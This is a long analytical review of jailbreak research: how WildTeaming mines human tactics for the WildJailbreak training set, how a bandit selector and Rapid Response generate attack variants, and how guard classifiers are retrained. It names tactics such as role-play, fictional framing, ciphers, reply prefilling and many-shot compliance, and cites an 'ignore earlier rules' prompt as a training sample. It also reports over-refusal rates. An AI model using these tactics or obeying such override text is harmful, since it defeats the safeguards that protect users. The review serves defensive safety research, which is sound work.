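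Smaller experiments on Vicuna-7B, with 41 other requests, suggest that the variety came from both the individual tactics and their combination. With a single random tactic per attack, WildTeaming scored 65.4 on the same measure, already above PAIR's 56.1. Four random tactics raised the score to 80.5, and using five or six brought no further gain. The share of requests with at least one success did not rise, so combining tactics helped the generator find further attacks on a request but not the first one.

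In the main comparison, the team combined three random tactics with a fixed one in every attack. The fixed tactic, which PAIR uses constantly, was to supply the opening words of the reply. On the 41 requests, this combination scored 86.8, compared with 80.5 for four random tactics, so part of WildTeaming's lead came from a tactic the researchers chose by hand.

The same 41 requests served to test the two classifiers:

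| Filtering | Attempts before first success | Score for up to five distinct attacks | Similarity among first five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.64 | 83.4 | 0.714 |
| Off-topic only | 2.95 | 83.9 | 0.715 |
| Low-risk only | 2.62 | 85.9 | 0.731 |
| Both | 2.46 | 86.8 | 0.731 |

Filtering cut the number of attempts by about a third because fewer useless prompts reached the target. It helped less with variety. The score rose by 3.4 points, but successful attacks also became slightly more alike, and this happened only with the low-risk classifier. All four versions succeeded at least once on 39 of the 41 requests.

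### Did the tactics get lost?

Successful WildTeaming attacks contained 39 to 61 tactic clusters per target model, compared with 26 to 30 for PAIR. Both counts are far below the 5,688 clusters in the logs, but because of how the team sampled and counted, the gap does not show that the generator dropped most of the human tactics.

The test was too small to use thousands of tactics. WildTeaming succeeded on about 150 of the 159 requests against a typical open model. If each of those requests contributed one successful attack with three randomly chosen tactics, the attacks would use about 450 tactics in total, counting repeats. Even if every cluster was equally likely to be chosen and every chosen tactic appeared in the finished attack, the attacks would include tactics from only about 430 different clusters.

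That is still far more than 61, but the team seems to have counted differently here. The mining procedure found 162 clusters in 400 PAIR attacks, whereas PAIR's successful attacks in this test contained at most 30. A smaller number of attacks cannot easily explain the drop. PAIR succeeded on 125 requests even against GPT-4, and a random 125 of the 400 attacks should contain at least 125/400 of the clusters on average, or about 50. Either the count in this test used broader clusters or it covered a narrower selection of attacks, so it would be a mistake to compare 61 with 5,688.

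The number of tactic clusters is also a poor measure of how much attacks differ. AutoDAN's attacks contained 36 to 40 clusters, more than PAIR's, even though they were nearly identical, with an average similarity above 0.95. One long template can include dozens of tactics.

Jiang and colleagues mention that some sampled tactics do not appear in the finished attacks because the generator treated them as irrelevant to the request. When they report how well models resist particular tactics, they group the attacks by the tactics sampled, whether or not the generator used them. Counting the dropped tactics would require comparing the tactics sampled for each attack with those a reader finds in the result.

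### How many combinations the training data covers

To build the WildJailbreak training data, the team sampled tactics only from the 500 most frequent clusters, leaving out the other 5,188 (91% of the total). There are good reasons for this cutoff, since users will try common tactics on a deployed model more often, and a very small cluster may be just an odd phrase from GPT-4. But the cutoff also removes the rarest human inventions before generation, because a tactic that only one or two users had thought of would end up in a small cluster.

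The effect on combinations is larger still. A pool of n clusters contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5,688 clusters contain 16,173,828. An adversarial prompt with k tactics likewise covers k(k − 1)/2 pairs. WildJailbreak's prompts started from two to seven tactics, which gives an average of 9⅓ pairs per prompt if each number is equally common. The 82,728 harmful prompts would then contain 772,128 pairs. If they had drawn on all 5,688 clusters, they would have covered at most about 4.8% of the possible pairs, and slightly less after excluding repeats.

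With 500 clusters, there are 124,750 possible pairs, or 0.8% of the original 16 million. The prompts contain enough pairs to cover each of these about six times, and under even sampling they would miss only around 0.2%. The 500 clusters also form 20.7 million sets of three, and the same prompts could cover at most 4.7% of those. So the training set includes close to all pairs of common tactics, a small share of larger combinations, and nothing that involves a rarer tactic.

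This arithmetic assumes that the team used each number of tactics equally often, that every cluster was equally likely, and that every sampled tactic appeared in the prompt. If all the prompts had used seven tactics, the 4.8% would be 10.7%. If the generator left out tactics, or the classifiers removed some combinations more than others, the true coverage would be lower. WildJailbreak also contains 78,706 harmless prompts that combine tactics in the same way, and including them would roughly double the number of pairs.

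The assumption of even sampling is plausible. The team built a test set of 2,000 prompts from the same 500 clusters, with one to five tactics per prompt. If they sampled evenly, each cluster would appear in about 12 prompts. Jiang and colleagues report success rates against 25 models for 11 of the tactics, and the steps between the possible rates imply that each tactic was used in 11 to 33 prompts. Sampling tactics in proportion to how often users employed them would have produced a much more uneven set, since a few tactics dominate the logs. The generated prompts may therefore be spread more evenly over the common tactics than the users' prompts were.

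### New attacks as recombinations of old tactics

WildTeaming is most useful for defense if new attacks are mostly new combinations of known tactics. A model trained on many combinations of the common tactics would then be prepared for most future attacks.

There is some support for this, since a few of the expert jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* stack several strategies together. Attacks discovered by models can also resemble human ones, as in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), where the generated prompts use expert and educational roles similar to the personas in older human jailbreaks. That resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained on text about human jailbreaks may be repeating them.

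*TRIDENT* (2025) offers a more direct test. It compares copies of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the same requests, disguised either with one of two automated methods or with a variety of tactics. The copy trained on varied tactics was the safest. Training also lowered the success of tactics missing from the data, which the paper attributes to similarities between tactics. But the unfamiliar tactic in the test was to give the model a persona, which closely resembles many ordinary role-play attacks. The result is encouraging for variations on known tactics, but it provides little evidence about tactics that don't resemble known ones.

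Recombination alone cannot produce a tactic that is missing from the pool, even though the 500 clusters behind WildJailbreak allow about 1.5 quadrillion different sets of seven. If no cluster describes ciphers, for example, a cipher can enter the data only when the generator adds one unprompted, in which case it does not come from a user.

Sampling a set of tactics also ignores their order. An expert may use one tactic to set up another, or wait for a reply before choosing the next step. A list of definitions does not capture this skill, and the restriction to single-turn conversations had already removed the clearest examples of it.

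### Choosing combinations by what has worked

WildTeaming combines tactics at random, so it is as likely to pick a combination that resembles its past failures as one that resembles its past successes. Zymet, Luo and colleagues at the bank Capital One replaced the random choice with a learned one in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026). They used 50,500 direct requests and 13,311 tactic descriptions from the WildTeaming project and kept Mixtral as the generator.

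Their selector is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from each result. In every round, it receives 500 random combinations of a request and a tactic. A small neural network predicts how likely each is to succeed, and how uncertain that prediction is. The selector then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution:

r ~ N(μ, σ²)

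Here μ is the predicted success and σ² reflects the uncertainty. The combination with the highest score goes to the generator, a guard classifier judges the target's reply, and the network learns from the verdict. A combination with high uncertainty has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets the highest score even when its predicted success is modest, which keeps the selector exploring. The selector can never reuse a combination that has succeeded, so it has to look for similar ones.

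The researchers tested two settings. The one they call "subtle" widens the distributions and explores more, while the "aggressive" one concentrates on what has worked. Each run consisted of 10,000 attempts:

| Target and method | Successful attacks | Different requests | Different tactic descriptions | Average similarity between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, random | 2,521 | 2,408 | 2,293 | 0.271 |
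| Mistral-7B, subtle | 3,626 | 3,021 | 2,904 | 0.270 |
| Mistral-7B, aggressive | 5,673 | 2,613 | 4,068 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3-70B, random | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3-70B, subtle | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Llama-3-70B, aggressive | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

Random selection has a much lower success rate here than in Jiang and colleagues' tests, mainly because the table reports success per attempt rather than per request.

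The subtle setting produced 44% more successful attacks than random selection on Mistral-7B and 77% more on Llama-3-70B, and its attacks were no more similar to each other than those from random selection. The aggressive setting found many more attacks, but they became increasingly similar. On Mistral-7B, the average similarity rose from 0.258 among the first 500 successes to 0.417 near the end of the run. Much of the growing similarity came from the requests, which drifted towards medical and health topics on Llama-3-70B.

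The tactics appear to have stayed varied even in the aggressive setting. On Mistral-7B, every 500 successes used about 480 different descriptions. Zymet and colleagues take this to mean that the targets guard against some kinds of request better than others, but not against particular kinds of tactic. However, a selector could use hundreds of different descriptions while staying within a single family. When the researchers clustered the descriptions that had worked against Llama-3-70B in the subtle setting, they found just nine families, four of which (fictional framing, role-play, obfuscation and legitimization) accounted for 89% of the total.

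Giving the generator three tactics instead of one made the requests in the aggressive setting more varied. On Llama-3.3-70B, successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but the number of different requests among them rose from 1,900 to 2,725. The learned preferences also carried over to other models. A selector trained in the aggressive setting on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25% of its attempts on Llama-3-70B without further training, compared with 9% for random selection.

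On HarmBench, the method eventually succeeded on every request against Mistral-7B and on 93% against Llama-3-70B. But it had up to 150 attempts per request, which raises the success rate even for weak attacks. The comparison also didn't include random selection with the same number of attempts, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from learning.

Because the selector learns from a guard classifier's output, it may also learn to select combinations that the classifier wrongly marks as successes. Zymet and colleagues note that their classifier can make such errors. They did not train a model on the attacks, so it is unknown whether attacks chosen by the learned selector make better safety data than randomly chosen ones.

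The selector also never adds tactics to the pool. Zymet and colleagues therefore still see value in methods that learn tactics from scratch by trial and error, although they note that earlier attempts produced only a few dozen new tactics over many trials.

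## What models learn from the WildJailbreak data

Unlike Zymet and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues trained a model on the attacks they generated. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports how well that model resisted new attacks from the same pipeline and older, human-written jailbreaks.

### The four parts of the dataset

WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 pairs, each with a prompt and the response that a model should learn to give.

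| Part | Pairs | Source of the prompt | Source of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Refusal by GPT-3.5 |
| Direct, harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 | Answer by GPT-3.5 |
| Adversarial, harmful | 82,728 | Direct harmful requests, rewritten by Mixtral or GPT-4 | Refusal copied from the direct request |
| Adversarial, harmless | 78,706 | Direct harmless requests, rewritten by Mixtral or GPT-4 | New answer by GPT-3.5 |

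Some of the direct harmless prompts use alarming words innocently, as in a question about exterminating pests at home. Others raise a sensitive topic for a good reason, as when a buyer asks how to tell whether a work of art is stolen. The adversarial harmless prompts put questions like these in prompts that look like jailbreaks. In one, the user tells the model to ignore its earlier rules and speak in code, and then asks why left-handed people face prejudice, which a good model should answer.

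To select the adversarial harmless prompts, the researchers kept the prompts their classifier marked as low-risk instead of discarding them. The classifier misjudged about one in five adversarial prompts in their own check, so this part of the data probably includes some harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 write a refusal to each direct harmful request, instructing it to warn the user and suggest a better way to reach their goal. They then attached the same refusal to every disguised version of the request (the adversarial harmful prompts) without showing those versions to GPT-3.5. There are about 1.65 disguised versions per direct request, so many refusals appear more than once. Copying avoids the risk that the jailbreaks would work on GPT-3.5. On the 2,000 attacks in WildJailbreak's test set, three versions of that model complied between 44% and 61%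 of the time. A copied refusal also responds to the underlying request and ignores the story around it, which may be a useful habit for a model to learn, but it doesn't explain how the disguise worked.

### The 2024 experiment

Jiang and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on 300,000 general examples from Tulu2Mix and 200,000 pairs from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each of its four parts. They first removed the existing refusals from Tulu2Mix, because some opened with a refusal but then complied anyway.

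They ran several tests of resistance, and three of them are the most useful for comparing generated attacks with human ones. One consists of 159 direct requests from HarmBench. Another places HarmBench requests inside human-written jailbreak templates from a collection known as "Do Anything Now", for a total of 300 prompts. The third is WildJailbreak's own test set, which the pipeline generated from HarmBench requests and the 500 commonest tactic clusters. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

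| Training data | Direct requests | Human-written templates | WildJailbreak's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu2Mix | 20.8 | 49.7 | 60.4 |
| Tulu2Mix without refusals | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Tulu2Mix without refusals, plus WildJailbreak | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 |

The top row is the fairer baseline for a developer deciding whether to switch datasets, since nobody would deploy the model in the middle row. The middle row is the right baseline for measuring what WildJailbreak added, and all the later comparisons in the experiment use it.

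The improvement came with little loss elsewhere. The new model refused 1.6% of 250 harmless adversarial prompts, the same share as the model trained on the original mixture. On XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, it refused 8.8% of harmless questions, compared with 9.6% for the earlier model. XSTest was not entirely new to it, however, because GPT-4 had written WildJailbreak's harmless prompts partly from XSTest's categories. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, were almost identical. The score on a test of truthfulness fell from 50.8 to 48.2.

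Two older public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, did much worse. When the researchers added either one, the human-written templates still succeeded 68% to 69% of the time, slightly more often than with no safety data. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because both datasets pair a better response with a worse one, and the better one can still be poor.

### From 1.7% to 14.0%

After training, the human-written templates succeeded about eight times as often as the pipeline's own attacks. Both tests used HarmBench requests and the same HarmBench classifier, so the difference probably comes from how the prompts disguise those requests.

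Before the safety data was added, the human templates succeeded less often than the generated attacks, 66.0% against 71.0%, which is evidence against the explanation that they are simply stronger jailbreaks. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had filtered the generated attacks for difficulty, starting with about 12,000 candidates and keeping those that succeeded against at least one of several weak models. Still, WildJailbreak eliminated almost 98% of the successes on its own test and about 79% of those on the human templates, and a difference in starting difficulty would have to be large to explain that gap.

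A more likely cause is that the generated test is familiar to the models, because it shares its tactic clusters, generators and filters with the training data. Jiang and colleagues describe the test as in-distribution, though they took steps to make it less so. None of its requests appear in the training set, and they replaced stock openings such as "Imagine you are" with synonyms. That phrase occurs 6,668 times in the harmful adversarial training prompts, even after the team had removed some repetitive openings. Replacing a few phrases doesn't change the rest of the generators' style, which a model can learn to recognise.

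The 14.0% figure comes from fairly familiar attacks. Casting the model as a character without rules is common in public jailbreaks, and it is one of the tactics WildTeaming mined from the chat logs. The researchers also included "Do Anything Now" prompts in the data for their low-risk classifier, which helped decide what went into WildJailbreak. So the human templates tested new wording more than new tactics. Someone with a tactic outside the 500 clusters might well do better than 14%.

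Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on the "Do Anything Now" collection instead of WildJailbreak. The human templates then succeeded 27.3% of the time, almost twice as often as against the model trained on WildJailbreak. Training on WildJailbreak's generated attacks therefore gave considerable protection against the human ones. The reverse was not true, since generated attacks still succeeded 68.3% of the time against the model trained on the human collection. The two datasets also differ in size, response quality and whether they include harmless prompts, and the last difference matters a great deal. These results therefore don't establish that synthetic variety is better than human originals.

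### Why the harmless attacks matter

The researchers repeated the training with only some of the four parts. Each row shows which parts they added to a version of Tulu2Mix that has no refusals. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless adversarial prompts that the model refused, all in percent.

| Parts added | Direct requests | Human-written templates | Own test | Harmless adversarial prompts refused |
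|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Both harmful parts | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Both adversarial parts | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |
| Both direct parts | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 2.0 |

The human templates succeeded 44.3% of the time when the WildJailbreak training data included only adversarial harmful prompts. Adding the harmless adversarial prompts lowered the rate to 16.0%. This is surprising at first, since the added examples only show the model giving helpful answers.

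The most plausible explanation is that the model trained on attacks alone learned to refuse anything that sounds like the generator, a shortcut that training on harmless prompts in the same style discourages. The shortcut stops 99% of attacks on the pipeline's own test, but it also led the model to refuse over half of the harmless prompts in the same style, and it fails on human jailbreaks that are written differently. The refusals seem tied to the disguise, because the model trained on both harmful parts refused only 10% of XSTest's harmless direct questions.

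The model trained on both harmful parts of the data had the lowest attack success rate on the pipeline's own test, 0.2%. But attacks using human-written templates succeeded against it more than twice as often as against the model trained on all four parts, so a developer who relied only on the pipeline's test would have chosen the wrong model.

Adding the harmless prompts also made the training set larger, but other runs suggest that the composition of the data mattered more than the amount. In one run with half as much general data and 50,000 adversarial pairs, split evenly between harmful and harmless, human templates succeeded only 9.0% of the time. If the ablations used 50,000 pairs from each part, as the main experiment did, that run had half as many harmful examples as the one that scored 44.3%.

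Direct and adversarial prompts were poor substitutes for each other. The model trained on both direct parts refused nearly all direct requests but complied with most of the generated attacks. The model trained on both adversarial parts was weak on direct requests instead, complying with 20.8% of them, even though it had learned from refusals that GPT-3.5 originally wrote for direct requests. Some of what it learned apparently depended on the request being disguised.

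### How much data is enough?

To find out how the amount of safety data affects the result, Jiang and colleagues added between 2,000 and 60,000 WildJailbreak pairs, drawn evenly from the four parts, to 150,000 general examples. Attack success rates fell as follows:

| Pairs added | Human-written templates | Own test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.7% | 72.5% |
| 2,000 | 33.7% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
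| 20,000 | 23.0% | 4.6% |
| 40,000 | 12.3% | 4.5% |
| 60,000 | 14.3% | 2.3% |

The first 2,000 pairs produced most of the improvement, but the researchers conclude that a robust model needs far more, up to 60,000 in these runs, to score above 95% on a combined measure of safety and helpfulness.

From 40,000 pairs onwards, the success rate of the human templates stayed at 12% to 14%, and it was still 14.0% in the main experiment, which used 200,000 pairs and twice the general data. Over the same range, the success rate on the pipeline's own test kept falling, from 4.5% to 1.7%. The plateau is only suggestive, because there was one run per size and chance alone can shift a rate measured on 300 human-written prompts by a couple of points. But it is what one would expect if the later examples mostly taught the model more about the pipeline's own style. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama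 2, trained on the full mixture, did somewhat better, with the human templates succeeding 10.7% of the time.

### The missing control

None of these runs isolates the contribution of the human tactics. That would require training on adversarial data in which Mixtral and GPT-4 disguised the same requests without any tactics from the chat logs, while keeping the number of prompts, the filters, the refusals and the harmless counterparts the same. If the success rate of human jailbreaks stayed at 14%, the mined tactics would have added nothing measurable, whereas a rate of 30% would mean they had helped a lot.

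The existing runs can't replace this experiment. The training data for the direct-request model contained no adversarial prompts of any kind, with or without human tactics. The "Do Anything Now" collection contained human prompts but otherwise had little in common with the other training sets. A less demanding experiment would keep the volume fixed and vary the number of tactic clusters, say 50, 500 and 5,000, to test whether a wider range of human tactics matters. Jiang and colleagues varied only the volume and the mix of data components.

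*WildGuard* (2024) provides related evidence from a guard classifier trained on synthetic prompts, prompts from real users and prompts written by paid annotators. It reports how leaving out each source affected the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of harmful items it catches. Without the real users' prompts, F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test made of real conversations with a chatbot. Without the adversarial data, F1 fell by more than 8.4 points on the adversarial prompts in the classifier's own test.

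So human prompts contributed something that the synthetic ones did not replace, at least for recognising other human prompts. But this result concerns whole user messages, whereas WildJailbreak passes on mostly descriptions of tactics. The developers also removed the human prompts without replacing them with an equal number of synthetic ones.

### Later models that use the data

The Allen Institute for AI, which helped create WildJailbreak, later used it in its own open models. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a fine-tuning mixture of 939,344 prompts, 50,000 of them from WildJailbreak. When the developers removed all three of their safety datasets, the 8-billion-parameter model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. They did not remove WildJailbreak by itself, so its share of the drop is unknown. The safety average also fell during later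 stages of training, to 87.2 and then 85.5, even though the first of those stages included WildJailbreak prompts.

For a newer family of models, the institute kept the prompts and replaced the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports using about 41,000 WildJailbreak prompts, with new reasoning and answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. The fine-tuned model averaged 65.8 on the developers' safety tests, far below the earlier model's 93.1. The gap shows that a collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a safe model, though the two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 68.8 to 83.6 when the developers continued its reinforcement learning on the same data.

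*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) provides better evidence that the responses matter. Its method trains a model to draft an answer and check it for harm before replying. A model trained this way on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples resisted several kinds of jailbreak better than one trained on all 262,000 original pairs. Adding attacks from three automated methods to the training data improved resistance further. The paper attributes this to exposure to a broader range of attacks, although exposure to the methods used in the test would have the same effect.

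The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how quickly a fixed set of attacks can lose its value for training. The developers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write eight responses to each harmful prompt in WildJailbreak. They discarded every prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because reinforcement learning needs a contrast between better and worse responses. This left 13,700 examples when the model reasoned before responding and 6,700 when it did not, roughly 10% and 5% of the harmful prompts.

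Those developers then tested their models on WildJailbreak's own test set. That is a reasonable check that the training worked, but the gap between 1.7% and 14.0% shows why it is weak evidence about other attacks. Newer work sometimes makes this distinction explicit. For example, *ReSI* (2026) also trains on WildJailbreak, but it labels the matching test "in-distribution" and measures resistance to adaptive attacks separately.

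Researchers disagree about whether the WildJailbreak test counts as new for models trained on WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard classifier. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) treats it as out-of-domain for such a classifier. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges, in reply to a reviewer, that both datasets draw on WildChat and that a shared style could inflate scores. To estimate the effect, the researchers tested their detector on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that share little wording with WildGuardMix and use attack strategies they considered absent from it. The detector did only modestly worse, which suggests that overlap explains a small part of its performance. But the researchers list fictional framing among the absent strategies, and fictional scenarios are the most common tactic in the logs that WildTeaming mined, so the subset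 may be more familiar than it looks.

Over-refusal of disguised but harmless prompts remains a problem for some newer training methods. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training on the hardest half of a pool of prompts with training on a random half. In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter model refused 66.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts after training on the hardest half and 52.4% after training on the random half. Selecting the most effective attacks for training can evidently make a model refuse more harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

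There seems to be no published test in which people attacked a model trained on WildJailbreak. The human templates from 2024 are old and public, and later evaluations rely mostly on fixed prompts or automated attackers. Fortress, a set of 500 adversarial prompts written by experts on national security and public safety, would be a partial substitute. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses it alongside a sample of WildJailbreak's test. Running Fortress on models trained with and without the mined tactics would take fairly few resources. But its prompts are also fixed, so they cannot show what an expert would try after seeing the first few attempts fail.

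## Rapid Response and the use of one observed attack

Jiang and colleagues built WildJailbreak to prepare models for attacks in advance. Peng and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, assume instead that some attacks will succeed whatever a developer does beforehand. They note that people broke one leading defense within hours of its release, and that a decade of work on defending image recognition against similar attacks achieved little. They propose Rapid Response, in which developers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block a whole new class of them after seeing a few examples.

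Variety is useful in automated red teaming, where the goal is to find attacks that nobody has seen, but proliferation is meant to produce close relatives of an attack the developer already has. A variant that departs from the observed strategy is therefore a mistake, even if it would work as a jailbreak.

### From one attack to a thousand variants

The defense is Llama Guard 2, a guard classifier that reads each prompt before the chatbot does. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful reply afterwards, for example in a slow review of the logs, but not while the chatbot is writing it.

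When the review finds one successful jailbreak, the generator, Llama 3.1 70B, receives the whole prompt along with a different harmful request. It summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt applying it to the new request. The researchers supply the opening of the generator's answer so that it does not refuse. They repeat this for many requests, up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. Because the generator has the original attack as well as its own summary, it can still use the details that made the attack work if the summary omits them.

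The team then fine-tunes the guard on the observed attacks and their variants (about 6,000 prompts in most runs) and an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat. They adjust the guard's threshold so the system refuses as often on the training data as before.

Rapid Response also tests four other defenses built from the same variants: text patterns that match known attacks, a simple classifier on embeddings, a guard model given the five most similar known attacks along with each new prompt, and a short reminder added to the end of the user's message.

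### Six strategies and their altered versions

The test used six published attack strategies. For each one, the researchers devised an altered version to imitate an attacker who adapts to a new defense:

| Strategy | Altered version |
|---|---|
| A model rewrites the request until it works | Adds translated words, stray characters and misspellings |
| The request sits inside a fill-in task | Uses a different kind of task |
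| The prompt asks for a warning in place of a refusal | Adds an instruction about how to begin the reply |
| The prompt includes many examples of compliance | Includes more examples |
| The conversation escalates over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| The request is in code | Uses a different code |

The team used three separate sets of 100 harmful requests: one to collect attacks for the defense to observe, one to test the same strategies, and one to test the altered versions. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind the guard.

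Given one example of each attack strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on the same strategies and 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on altered versions. Text patterns also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same strategies, but their effectiveness dropped much more than the guard's on the altered versions.

To measure the effect on ordinary users, Peng and colleagues counted refusals on WildChat prompts, after two moderation tools had filtered out inappropriate content. Fine-tuning made the guard refuse only slightly more of these prompts. This test is fairly easy because the guard had trained on prompts from the same collection, and the researchers suspect that part of the good result comes from fitting the guard to WildChat.

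Ordinary chats also contain few harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, so the WildChat test would probably miss over-refusal of such prompts. Peng and colleagues added none to their training data, and leaving them out led to heavy over-refusal in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

### How much the variants contributed

In the experiment most informative about amplification, the team used one observed example of each attack strategy and varied the number of generated variants from none to 1,000 per strategy. When there were fewer variants, the team repeated the data until the training set reached its usual size, so with no variants the guard trained on many copies of the same few prompts.

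The average attack success rate against the guard, across the original and altered strategies, fell from 12% without variants to about 1.3% with the maximum number of variants. The amount of training was the same in both cases, so the roughly ninefold improvement must come from the content of the variants. Neither the injury classifier nor WildJailbreak had as clean a control.

Even without any generated prompts, copies of one observed prompt per strategy removed about two-thirds of the successes, on a rough estimate that assumes the two test sets started from similar rates. The reductions of 99.6% and 93.6% leave 0.4% and 6.4% of the original successes, or 3.4% on average, so a final rate of 1.3% implies a starting rate of about 38%.

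Every variant combined new wording with a new harmful request, so it is also unclear which change helped. A guard trained on only one request could easily learn to detect that request rather than the strategy. A useful control would have kept the observed prompt's wording and inserted 1,000 different requests. If that had also lowered the rate to about 1.3%, the generator's rewriting would have added almost nothing.

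More variants helped some defenses much more than others. Attack success rates roughly halved against text patterns and the embedding classifier. The reminder text started out better than the fine-tuned guard but barely improved, and ended up worse.

Using a stronger generator helped less, and less consistently, than generating more variants. Among generators ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, switching from the weakest to the strongest lowered the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, but some increases in capability brought no improvement. The other defenses hardly benefited. Peng and colleagues suggest that general ability may matter less than how varied a generator's output is, how readily it refuses to write attacks, and how closely it resembles the model behind the original attacks.

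Many variants were not faithful to the original. In one example, the generator kept the encoding, but the decoded message asked how to secure a network. In another, it kept the instruction to warn instead of refusing but replaced the dangerous device with an emergency signal for a local community. The training set's size, about 1,000 attacks for each strategy, suggests that the team kept such failures and labeled them as attacks. A guard trained on them may learn to block any prompt that uses these techniques, whether or not the request is harmful.

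### How new were the altered attacks?

The altered attacks show that the guard learned more than the exact wording of what it had observed. An attacker whose usual prompt stops working may well change the code or add misspellings, so these attacks are a reasonable stand-in for the attacker's next attempt.

Each altered attack keeps the central idea of its strategy. Peng and colleagues chose the alterations themselves and used existing software to produce the attacks. Nobody studied the updated guard and tried to get past it, and the test does not include a seventh strategy that was left out of the guard's update. The strategies were also public before the experiment, so for some of them, the observed attack may only have prompted the generator to reproduce what it had already learned.

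### Later attacks written by people

Anthropic has since tried proliferation on attacks that people wrote. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, describes a test with about 16,000 prompts from red teamers who had attacked an earlier system. The company split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained a classifier on those variants. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

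This is better evidence than the altered attacks, because the later prompts came from people with ideas of their own, but they wrote them against the old system, not the retrained one. Red teamers also tend to refine an approach over many attempts, so the later half may contain many refined versions of attacks from the earlier half. Anthropic does not report how well a classifier would have done with only the original prompts from the earlier half, so the contribution of the variants is unknown.

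The new classifier also blocked more harmless material. On a set of advanced biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that generating more harmless biology data would lower it.

How much later attacks resemble earlier ones depends partly on how people write jailbreaks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 dated jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks were written by humans and work with many different requests. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own past classifications, with no new human labels, lowered the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts.

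Most new jailbreaks in this collection were therefore similar enough to older ones for the detector to recognise them, and proliferation should work best under those conditions. The collection may exaggerate the similarity because Piet and colleagues drew many of the jailbreaks from a website in proportion to users' votes, so popular prompts could keep reappearing. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

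Weekly retraining failed on completely new kinds of attack, because a detector that misses an attack also mislabels it. The researchers built a separate monitor for these attacks. It extracts the disguise from the request, attaches it to several other requests that a model should refuse, and checks whether the model complies, so it identifies a jailbreak by its effect rather than its wording. When each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the monitor missed 4.1% of attacks overall and the retrained detector missed 0.2%, but the monitor caught some machine-generated attacks that the detector had missed. In a rapid-response system, a monitor like this could supply the first example of a new tactic.

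### A production system at Sangfor

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that the Chinese technology company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its guard classifier. Security staff confirm each new threat and supply a description and at least 30 examples. If the threat is a new tactic, a model turns this material into rewriting rules, such as rules for putting a request into classical Chinese. Several generators then apply the rules to plain requests from the company's collection. Each round produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless.

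Some of the harmless examples also use the new disguise, which addresses the gap in Peng and colleagues' data. Sangfor's original guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After training on both harmful and harmless examples, the guard caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones. In this case, the generated data helped mainly by reducing the number of harmless prompts the guard blocked.

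The system went through six rounds, each in response to a threat that had got past the guard in live traffic. Ming and colleagues tested every version of the guard on all six threats, including those it had not yet trained on. This makes it possible to see how much the earlier rounds helped with a later threat. The table gives F1 scores for the five threats that had at least one round before their own:

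| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own round | After its own round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Disguise in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

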